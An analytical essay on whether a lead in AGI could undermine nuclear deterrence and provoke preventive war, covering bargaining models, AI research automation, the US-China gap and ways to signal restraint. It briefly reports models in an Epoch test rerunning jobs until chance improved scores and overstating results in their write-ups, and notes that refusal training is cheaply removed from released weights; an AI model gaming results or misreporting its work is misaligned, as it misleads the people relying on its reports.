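Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to shift military power far enough. His chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, begins by explaining that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy that has beaten it on the battlefield. Previously, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities.

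North Korea is his example. Its economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's, about 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. In an earlier age it would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power, but with nuclear weapons it can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads and far more money, but has not been able to make North Korea disarm.

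If AGI made a country enormously rich, the same limit would apply. Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win this auction if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its own survival were at stake.

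To escape this limit, the leader would need either a first strike that prevented any serious reply or a nearly perfect defense. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real target. An AGI can learn to manage air traffic because the system runs every day, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the chance of success for a strike that happens only once and has so many uncertain steps.

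A cyberattack might instead cut the links between the follower's government and its weapons. The break would probably be temporary, so the leader would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored. The follower could isolate its systems from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper. Even a complete loss of contact might not prevent retaliation. As Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation.

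A perfect missile defense would be harder still, according to Fearon. Decoys could overwhelm it, and hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Even if it stopped every missile, the follower could send bombs in underwater drones or smuggle them into the leader's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that if AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

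Fearon objects to arguments that assume AGI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics, because no policy could then protect anyone. Even an AGI could not predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, so a general who chose a line of attack that way would remain unpredictable at least until the order went out. But Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of generals and political leaders, and he suspects that it would create bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

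### Finding every weapon at once

Much of the case for a disarming strike depends on sensor fusion, which combines data from satellites, sonar, radar and other sources into one picture. AI might detect faint signs of a submarine that human analysts would miss. It could also narrow the area in which a missile truck might be hiding, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to be sure of hitting it.

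Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), on which Fearon draws, argues that more data and faster computers will not give an attacker a complete picture. Lin's review of the book (2025) explains that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To decide what to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of which data to trust, and cannot get one from the same unreliable data.

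The other difficulty comes from the theory of computation. Any set of sensor readings fits many possible arrangements of the enemy's forces. More readings rule some of them out, but also make it harder to work out which arrangements fit all the readings. In the worst cases, the work grows faster than any increase in computing power can match, and the calculation would take too long to be of use to an attacker.

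Lin also identifies the main weaknesses of this argument. The argument concerns the worst cases, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. An approximate answer may also need far less computing than an exact one. These are good objections when the aim is to win a battle, but a disarming strike leaves much less room for error, since a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The follower can also make the problem harder on purpose, because it knows its own forces and can test decoys and other countermeasures against them, while the attacker has to guess what it will meet.

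The physical obstacles to finding submarines are large even without deception. 80,000 Hours' guests point out that seawater blocks radar, that submarines move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and that they are quiet enough to have collided with each other underwater. A state could also take countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It could play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers to mislead listeners. On land, it could cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster.

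Knowing where a launcher is may not be enough to destroy it. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the attacker must also send the location to its weapons, and the launcher may have moved by the time they arrive. He acknowledges that this argument depends on how quickly batteries, communications and missiles improve along with AI.

There is some historical evidence that nuclear forces can be temporarily vulnerable. For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were fairly noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect future advantages to be similarly incomplete, unless AI advances so fast that rivals have no time to respond.

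### If weapons become cheap

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the strongest answer to Fearon and Geist. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear state has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, so a state with a large lead in AI could pay for several huge projects at once.

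The attacker could search the oceans with a large constellation of satellites. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers might find even a stationary one down to about 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The same radar satellites would track missile trucks. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that survived the first strike, so the attacker would not need to find every weapon. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands.

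The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what a weapon costs with what it costs to defeat it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defense will run out of money first. The predicted tenfold reduction in the interceptor's cost would only make the two prices equal. The $100,000 interceptor that Pimpale imagines would reverse the advantage, but it would require a hundredfold reduction.

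Even a tenfold reduction in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending goes to work that AI could automate. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent, and administration and sales take about 21 or 22 percent. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. The rest of the tenfold reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and components. Pimpale thinks this is realistic, because the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

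The follower would not need to build a missile for every interceptor, because decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors used against them. An orbital defense also would not stop a bomb hidden on a ship. Still, Pimpale's argument shows that Fearon's assumes the follower can afford countermeasures and has time to put them in place. If the leader could build new systems much faster and more cheaply for many years, the past success of countermeasures between rivals with similar technology would be a poor guide.

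The leader would also have to succeed in all these projects together and trust a system it had never used in a real war. Fearon and Geist have the better case if the lead is of ordinary size, but nobody has good evidence either way about a lead so large that the follower could no longer respond.

### Retaliation in Powell's condition

In Powell's condition, retaliation raises d, the share of value that war destroys. If AGI made the leader's army unbeatable but left the follower's nuclear forces intact, the condition would still fail, because war would destroy more than half of the value.

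The result is very different if AGI removes the follower's ability to retaliate. Suppose the leader will be able to disarm the follower next year and take everything without loss. Let δ be 0.96, so a yield of 1 per year is worth 25 in total. A war today would destroy 90 percent of that value, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 25 = 1.25 to the follower. Peace is worth at most 1, this year's yield, because the leader could take everything from next year on. The follower does better to fight, even though the war would be ruinous.

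If some retaliation remained possible after the breakthrough, the leader would give up something to avoid it. The table shows how much difference this makes, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Share of value that a war after the breakthrough would destroy | The most that peace could be worth to the follower | Powell's condition holds if a war today would destroy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | less than 92 percent |
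| 1 percent | 1.2 | less than 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.4 | less than 73 percent |
| 25 percent | 7.0 | less than 44 percent |
| 50 percent | 13.0 | it cannot hold |

When a war today would destroy 90 percent of the value, the condition fails if the follower keeps even a small ability to retaliate, enough for a later war to destroy slightly more than 1 percent. The leader's first strike and defenses would have to be almost perfect to justify a desperate attack by the follower today.

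These figures are based on the follower getting the best peace that the leader could credibly offer. In Fearon's original model, the rising state keeps all the savings from peace. The follower would then get nothing after the breakthrough, because it could not win a war, so it would fight today as long as war destroyed less than 92 percent. That would be true even if its nuclear weapons survived.

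Fearon's comparison with an auction suggests why a nuclear state should do better than this. It can resist a demand without having to win a war, simply by creating a risk of nuclear war that the leader is unwilling to accept. A surviving deterrent therefore not only makes war more destructive but also lets the follower keep part of what the two sides save by avoiding war.

The share of the stakes that a war would destroy also depends on what the follower thinks it could lose. If the follower fears for its independence, it may count everything it has as at stake, but a nuclear war would still destroy most of that.

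### Territory and cyber operations

Fearon concedes that AGI could change the outcome of wars over territory that is not vital to a nuclear state. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and AGI could give a similar advantage to whoever first used it well on the battlefield. One of Fearon's examples is Taiwan, where China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack. But he expects AGI to help defenders more than attackers once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground.

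A government that expected AGI to settle such a dispute in its rival's favor might want to fight over the territory first. Powell's condition is easier to meet if the war stays limited. If the loss from fighting equaled a fifth of the territory's value, p would have to rise by more than 0.25. The risk of escalation quickly raises that threshold. If the loss from a nuclear war were 20 times the territory's value, a 1 percent chance of one would bring the total expected loss to about 40 percent of that value, and p would have to rise by more than 0.67. With a 5 percent chance, the expected loss would exceed the value of the territory, and no shift in p would be large enough to meet the condition.

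Fearon also takes cyber operations seriously, because a side that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other's communications might gain a large conventional advantage for a time. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, explains that cyberattacks have mostly had limited effects so far, largely because few people have the necessary expertise, and that AI could make them more important by relieving that shortage. If both sides could penetrate each other's systems, however, neither could be sure that its own weapons would work. Fearon thinks this might make them slightly more reluctant to start a war.

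### Confidence in the deterrent

The size of the shift depends mainly on whether the follower could still retaliate after a first strike, or believes it could. The leader cannot test a disarming strike, which should make it cautious. But the follower cannot test its deterrent against an unfamiliar AGI either, so it may fear a strike that the leader would never attempt.

Suppose the follower thinks AGI may remove its deterrent next year and that nothing else will change. In the example where war today would destroy 90 percent of the value, Powell's condition holds only if the follower is about 99 percent sure that it will lose the deterrent. The threshold drops to 79 percent if the leader would keep all the savings from peace. If war today would destroy only half of the value, the two thresholds are about 71 and 13 percent. A government that underestimates the damage from war may therefore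 attack when it is much less sure of losing its deterrent.

States that doubt their deterrent have less drastic options than war, but these can be dangerous too. They may build more weapons, prepare to launch as soon as they detect an attack, or let local commanders decide when to fire. Fearon concedes that efforts to restore a second-strike capability could create new risks even if they succeed. Horowitz expects states with less confidence in their nuclear forces to take more risks with AI, for example by automating parts of those forces. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to do this than the United States. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war even if neither government had chosen war as a way to stop the other's AGI.

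## Would an AGI lead come suddenly and last?

An AGI that could overcome a rival's nuclear forces would meet Powell's condition only if it did so quickly, because a slow shift in power gives the leader time to make concessions. Krainin found that a slower shift can also cause war, but only if both sides expect it to continue for years. The danger therefore depends on how fast a lead in AI would turn into usable power. It also depends on whether the follower could later reverse the lead, although a short lead is not always safer than a lasting one.

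### How fast AI research is moving

People who expect a sudden lead usually expect AI to take over AI research. Once models could design and train their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, progress would no longer be limited by the pace of human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how far the company has moved in that direction. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code, and by 2025 AI agents were sometimes writing entire files.

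The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates that the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. But in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

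In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish a task without human help.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March 2026 | Completed unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

The results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. Some of the improvement could come from a better choice of tasks.

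Completing an assigned task is also easier than finding something new. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

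The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but the models still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks, though they call recent progress exceptionally fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for each research project, but the researchers who had originally done the project rejected the agents' work.

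The slowest part of research may limit how fast the whole can go. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times faster. OpenAI expects the main bottlenecks to become computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much AI the company's researchers use, not how much they discover.

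A sudden acceleration in the next few years is plausible on this evidence, but it has not happened yet. Google DeepMind's safety thresholds include one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that greatly accelerates it. The company says its Gemini 4 Argon model has reached neither. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates about a 30 percent chance that DeepMind will report crossing such a threshold by the end of 2027.

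### From a better model to usable power

A government with a much better model would still have to turn it into military strength. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a force that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues compare AI adoption to that of electricity, which factories at first used only to replace their central source of mechanical power.

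New weapons also take a long time to build and learn to use. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, but Germany had worked out a better way to use them. Even the atomic bomb changed the balance slowly at first, because the United States had so few.

AI could shorten some of these delays, especially in design and testing. It would do less to speed up pouring concrete, training crews or rewriting war plans. The follower could watch the leader build much of the hardware needed for Pimpale's scheme to disarm a nuclear state, and would have years to respond.

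These delays matter less the longer the lead is. Suppose each state needs five years to equip its forces with a new generation of AI weapons, and the follower starts nine months after the leader. The leader is then never ahead by more than 15 percent of the program. If p would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 when only the leader had completed the program, and a partial lead raises p in proportion, this lead raises p by less than 0.05, far below the 0.25 that Powell's condition requires when war destroys a fifth of the value. But if equipping the forces took nine months or less, the leader would finish by the time the follower started, and p would rise by the full 0.3.

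Software is the most likely exception to the long delays, because a government can copy a model onto thousands of machines without building a weapon first. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. A lead in cyber operations could therefore become usable within weeks. The lead would probably not remove a rival's nuclear deterrent by itself, and a victim can start repairing its networks as soon as it notices an attack.

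### Whether rivals would catch up

The argument that a small lead would become permanent is based on AI automating AI research. The state with the better AI would use it to develop its next AI, and so pull further ahead. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, that explore how even a small lead could become decisive this way.

If automation made research ten times faster, a lead of nine months would equal seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. But the follower would reach the same point nine months later and speed up too. This compounding makes a lead larger but doesn't make it last longer. To make the lead last, the leader would also have to hold the follower back or secure much more of what research needs, such as money and chips.

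So far, the American lead over Chinese models shows little sign of growing by itself. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that Chinese models performed 10 to 15 percent worse than American ones on average over the year before the summer of 2026. The gap fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, though the Chinese state owns that newspaper. The gap narrowed while American researchers were rapidly increasing their use of AI agents.

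Other evidence points to a larger gap. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, some analysts thought China could soon be within "weeks" of the United States (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). A few days later, the American and British governments published their own tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was thus wide in cyber operations, where a lead could be used soonest. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

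These estimates are hard to combine. A difference of a few percent on a benchmark may represent two weeks of work or a year, and scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. The comparisons also cover only released models, while a national lead would depend on the best models that companies have kept to themselves. Still, the published estimates put the gap at months, and nobody has shown that it is steadily growing.

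Several things help a follower catch up. Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026), so a third country can start from a strong model without training its own. American companies keep their best weights secret, but a rival can steal them or train its own model on their models' answers, which is called distillation. China also doesn't depend on one company. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns near the top.

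The best reason to expect a lasting lead is computing power. A stolen model is of limited use without chips to run it on, and Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. They leave open whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. Ahmed attributes the Chinese labs' trouble partly to American export controls on chips and partly to a crackdown on distillation. If both measures hold, catching up could become harder just as automated research makes computing power more valuable. But Bloomberg Intelligence notes that Chinese companies have learned to do more with fewer resources.

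The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and spies helped the Soviet Union end it. The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted about three years. These cases suggest that a determined great power usually catches up, but they are a weaker guide to AGI than they look, because an AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, could help design its successor.

At the end of 2026, the evidence for a sudden lead is stronger than the evidence for a lasting one. Agents' success rate on medium-length research tasks doubled in seven months, while most estimates still put the gap between American and Chinese models at a year or less. The case for a sudden lead is much stronger in software than in military power as a whole, and these conclusions could change if AI learned to do research without people.

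### When a short lead is enough for war

In the bargaining models, whether the follower tolerates a lead it will soon erase depends on what the leader could lock in by fighting while it is strongest.

Suppose δ is 0.96, so a yield of 1 a year is worth 25 in total, and war destroys a fifth of that value. The follower has an even chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 25 = 10 to it. Next year a breakthrough will raise the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, but the year after that the follower will catch up and the odds will be even again.

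Suppose first that the leader could win a war during its one good year and keep the results. It could then secure 0.8 × 0.8 × 25 = 16, which leaves at most 9 for the follower. Even if the follower received all of this year's yield, the best credible peace would give it 1 + 0.96 × 9 = 9.64. That is less than 10, so the follower fights now. The follower's coming recovery doesn't help, because the leader's war would have settled everything before then.

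Now suppose the leader could demand everything during that year but could not win a war with lasting results. The follower gets half of this year's yield, nothing next year, and half of the yield in every later year. This is worth about 12, so the follower does better to wait. The table extends this calculation to longer leads.

| Years in which the leader takes everything | Value of peace to the follower | Value of fighting now |
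|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 10 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 10 |

If the leader cannot lock in its gains, its lead must last about six years before the follower prefers war, even on the extreme assumption that the follower gets nothing in the meantime. Whether the lead lasts therefore matters a great deal if the advantage is in trade, diplomacy or cyber operations, but much less if it would let the leader conquer the follower or destroy its nuclear forces, since a lead of a few months might be enough to do that.

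A follower that expects a short lead of the harmless kind mainly needs to hold out until it ends. Frelinger and Mueller recommend something similar for the United States. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever gets AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and would prepare defenses against an enemy's new weapons.

A preventive war also requires the follower to foresee the lead. In the models, the follower knows when the odds will change and can attack just beforehand, but a breakthrough that surprised everyone would leave no time to attack. Partly for this reason, Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a fast, open race could be safer than a slow one. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. In the same volume, Miles Brundage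 replies that speed is itself dangerous because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

### The leader's closing window

A state that takes the lead in AGI but expects its rival to catch up immediately becomes the declining state, so it too has a motive for preventive war.

In the example, the leader could secure 16 by fighting during its good year. If the leader kept the peace, the follower could give it all of that year's yield of 1. But from the following year, the follower could again secure 10 by fighting, so it could credibly promise the leader no more than 15. Peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.96 × 15 = 15.4 to the leader, so the leader would attack.

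This makes waiting worth much less to the follower than 9.64. If it waits, it will face a war that it has a 20 percent chance of winning, and that war is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 to it. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.96 × 4 = 4.84, less than half of what the follower could expect from fighting today. A permanent lead of the same size would be less dangerous in this respect, because a leader that expected to stay ahead would have no reason to hurry.

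This is why Burdette and Demelash consider the first state to get AGI more likely to attack. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, studies the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, both economies would grow fastest if the two governments cooperated, but each government does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The incentives to compete become stronger when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike. Only shared risks, such as losing control of the technology, create some room for cooperation.

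The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs and expected the monopoly to last longer. A state with AGI might hold back for similar reasons, since it would need time to build weapons and might overestimate how long its lead would last. But if it could use its advantage at once and could see its rival catching up month by month, it would have more reason to attack than Truman did.

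If Chinese laboratories keep catching up within months, China has less reason to fear permanent American dominance, but the United States has more reason to act quickly on any advantage it gains.

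## Can the leader in AGI promise restraint?

A follower that trusted the leader not to exploit AGI would have much less reason to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States could earn that trust if it were about to get powerful AI well before its rivals. They find that a rival would be very hard to convince if it were sure that the United States would gain dominance and wanted to use it, but easier to reassure if it doubted either point.

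### What the promise would cover

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy. The declining state in Fearon's model fears worse terms as well as destruction, so it needs a broader promise, which the rising state cannot credibly make. A leader in AGI could respect China's independence and still dictate terms to it on trade or Taiwan.

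Whether the narrower promise is enough depends on how destructive a war would be. Suppose again that δ is 0.96, that each side has an even chance of winning a war today, and that the leader could take everything after its breakthrough. The follower receives all of this year's yield and can then rely on a fixed share of the yield in every later year.

| Share of value that a war today would destroy | Value of fighting now | Later share needed to keep the peace |
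|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10 | 38 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.25 | 22 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.25 | about 1 percent |

If the follower's alternative is nuclear war, a believable guarantee of little more than survival might be enough. It would do less to prevent a limited strike from which the follower expected to suffer little harm.

Private companies build the most advanced AI, but the promise would have to come from the American government. Patell and Guest argue that the government can buy the companies' systems, and that rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the government. For example, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked it to the power of the American state. Patell and Guest also argue that restraint would be in the United States' own interest, since a preventive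 war would probably hurt the country badly even if it won.

### Two obstacles

A promise is usually believable when breaking it would hurt whoever made it. A huge gain in power can make that penalty too small to deter them, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If a government put up $100 billion as a guarantee and AGI then made its economy many times larger, it might hardly notice the loss. Foreign disapproval would also matter less to a country that no longer needed allies or trading partners.

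The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change. A president who wants only security may lose an election, or may come to want more once domination looks easy. No official has ever held that kind of power, so a rival can't judge from past behavior how anyone would use it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest test four ways to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. In their game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a costly signal, and the follower then decides whether to attack. If the follower does not attack, the leader becomes able to dominate it and chooses whether to do so.

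A state ties its hands by ensuring that it will lose something only if it breaks a promise, for example by making the promise in public. It bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterward. An installment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, comes later but also doesn't depend on what the state does. A state bears a reducible cost immediately but can recover it by acting in a certain way. For restraint, this could be a deposit that the state gets back only if it keeps its promise.

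Suppose domination is worth 8 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would do damage worth 3 to each side. The table shows how the aggressive leader would compare its options if the follower did not attack.

| What the leader does first | Payoff from dominating | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Ties its hands with a penalty of 5 | 3 | 0 |
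| Ties its hands with a penalty of 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Pays a sunk or installment cost of 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Pays a reducible cost of 9 | −1 | 0 |

Tying hands and reducible costs can work only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain from domination. Both kinds of leader then make the promise and keep it, so the follower never learns which kind it faces but doesn't need to.

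Sunk and installment costs of any size fail to make a promise of restraint credible, because the leader pays them whether or not it later dominates the follower. A large one could even mislead the follower, because an aggressive leader would pay more than a restrained one to avoid war. A restrained leader would pay at most 3, which is what the war would cost it, while an aggressive leader would pay up to 11, because it would also gain 8 from dominating later.

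Patell and Guest show that tying hands or a reducible cost could reveal an aggressive leader only if such a leader feared leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the follower might catch up, at least as much as it feared a preventive war. It would then refuse to make a sufficiently costly promise, and the follower would attack. The signal would therefore prevent war only if the leader was restrained.

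Penalties large enough to hold the leader to its promise are hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore them. Patell and Guest think the leader's reputation would still suffer, but probably not enough to keep it from breaking the promise.

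A government that is restrained now may become aggressive before AGI arrives. The follower keeps the peace only if the chance of this is no more than c/V, where c is what the follower would lose by going to war and V is what it would lose by being dominated. If c is 3 and V is 10, the follower tolerates a chance of up to 30 percent.

Patell and Guest present a change of aims as a way for tied hands to fail, but the result applies less widely than they suggest. A penalty of 9 would restrain an aggressive government whenever it took office. A change of aims matters if the penalty is smaller than the gain from domination, if a later government values domination more than anyone expected, or if that government can cancel the penalty.

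### Taking away the ability to dominate

A government could instead give up the ability to dominate, so that its rivals would not have to trust its aims. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing weapons that would disarm a rival. Or it could build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them, even on its own government's orders.

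Developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse prohibited requests, and users often find ways around its limits. A system that refused all weapons work might still make scientific discoveries that the military could use. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful research.

The guarantee would also have to hold for each new generation of AI, since today's systems help build their successors. A method for making an AI's aims permanent would itself be dangerous, because people might need to correct a mistake in them, or someone might make the wrong aims permanent.

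Even if the guarantee worked, a rival would have to verify that the systems it can see comply and that no others are running in secret. A single inspection would not be enough, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

Weapons could carry similar limits. In 1986 Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack, and its owner would have reason to fool it into unlocking for a first strike, while the enemy would have reason to keep it locked during a real attack. A rule that disables a missile inside another country's airspace is simpler, because it depends only on the missile's location. But rivals would still worry about all the American weapons that had no such limits.

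### Measures within reach

Some measures need no new technology. Patell and Guest think each would be too weak alone, but that several together might reassure a rival.

One way to promise restraint is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already pledged in the United Nations Charter to respect sovereignty. Officials might be able to get around such a rule, but a public process for changing it would make this harder. Chips could also enforce limits on the systems that run on them, though this technology may take several years to develop.

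Other measures would change who makes decisions and who oversees them. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Defense Department could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programs that use AI. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike.

Such a law might not cover an AI-run first strike if it were worded like a 2014 bill on war powers. That bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI-run strike might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner. New rules could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States was close to building weapons capable of such a strike.

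A state can give diplomatic assurances whether or not it means them, so they are weak evidence of its intentions. Regular talks could still help with the type shift problem by giving the other side a chance to notice if American aims were changing.

### Escrow

Escrow could make a reducible cost much larger. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. But if the assets came back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then and break the promise afterward.

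Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping many American AI chips in another country indefinitely. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A dominant United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its rival at once, before the host could destroy the chips.

Deciding how much to deposit is also hard. A sum that Congress would accept today might be trivial to a country with AGI. One speculative answer is to deposit things that AGI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Another is to increase the deposit as the economy grows.

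A related idea is automatic degradation, in which a first strike would trigger the shutdown of important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar feature, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically if one party reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But sanctions triggered by a false alarm are easier to undo than the loss of a country's defenses.

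Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they are not sure it should. So the arrangements strong enough to reassure a rival are the least likely to win political support.

### How much reassurance is enough

Skeptics argue that no promise can be strong enough. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, whom Patell and Guest quote, wrote in 2025 that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). By definition, no one else could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. A commitment device that relies on outside punishment would therefore fail once the state gained that advantage, which is when its rival would need the protection.

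This argument is strong if the rival is certain what will happen. Patell and Guest's main qualification is that a real government would probably be unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States is close to it, and whether the United States would use it. The rival has to decide whether to attack while it still has these doubts.

Suppose again that the follower would accept a 30 percent chance of being dominated. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that dominance is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39 percent, so the follower attacks. If American measures lower the chance of use to 60 percent, the risk falls to about 29 percent and the follower does not attack. If the follower were certain that dominance was possible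 and that the United States would achieve it, the chance of use would have to fall to 30 percent to prevent an attack.

The follower should tolerate more risk when war would be worse. If war reduced its payoff by 9 instead of 3, it would accept up to a 90 percent chance of being dominated. The game also assumes that an attack always stops the leader. If war still reduced the follower's payoff by 3 but an attack worked only half the time, the follower would tolerate a 60 percent chance of being dominated instead of 30.

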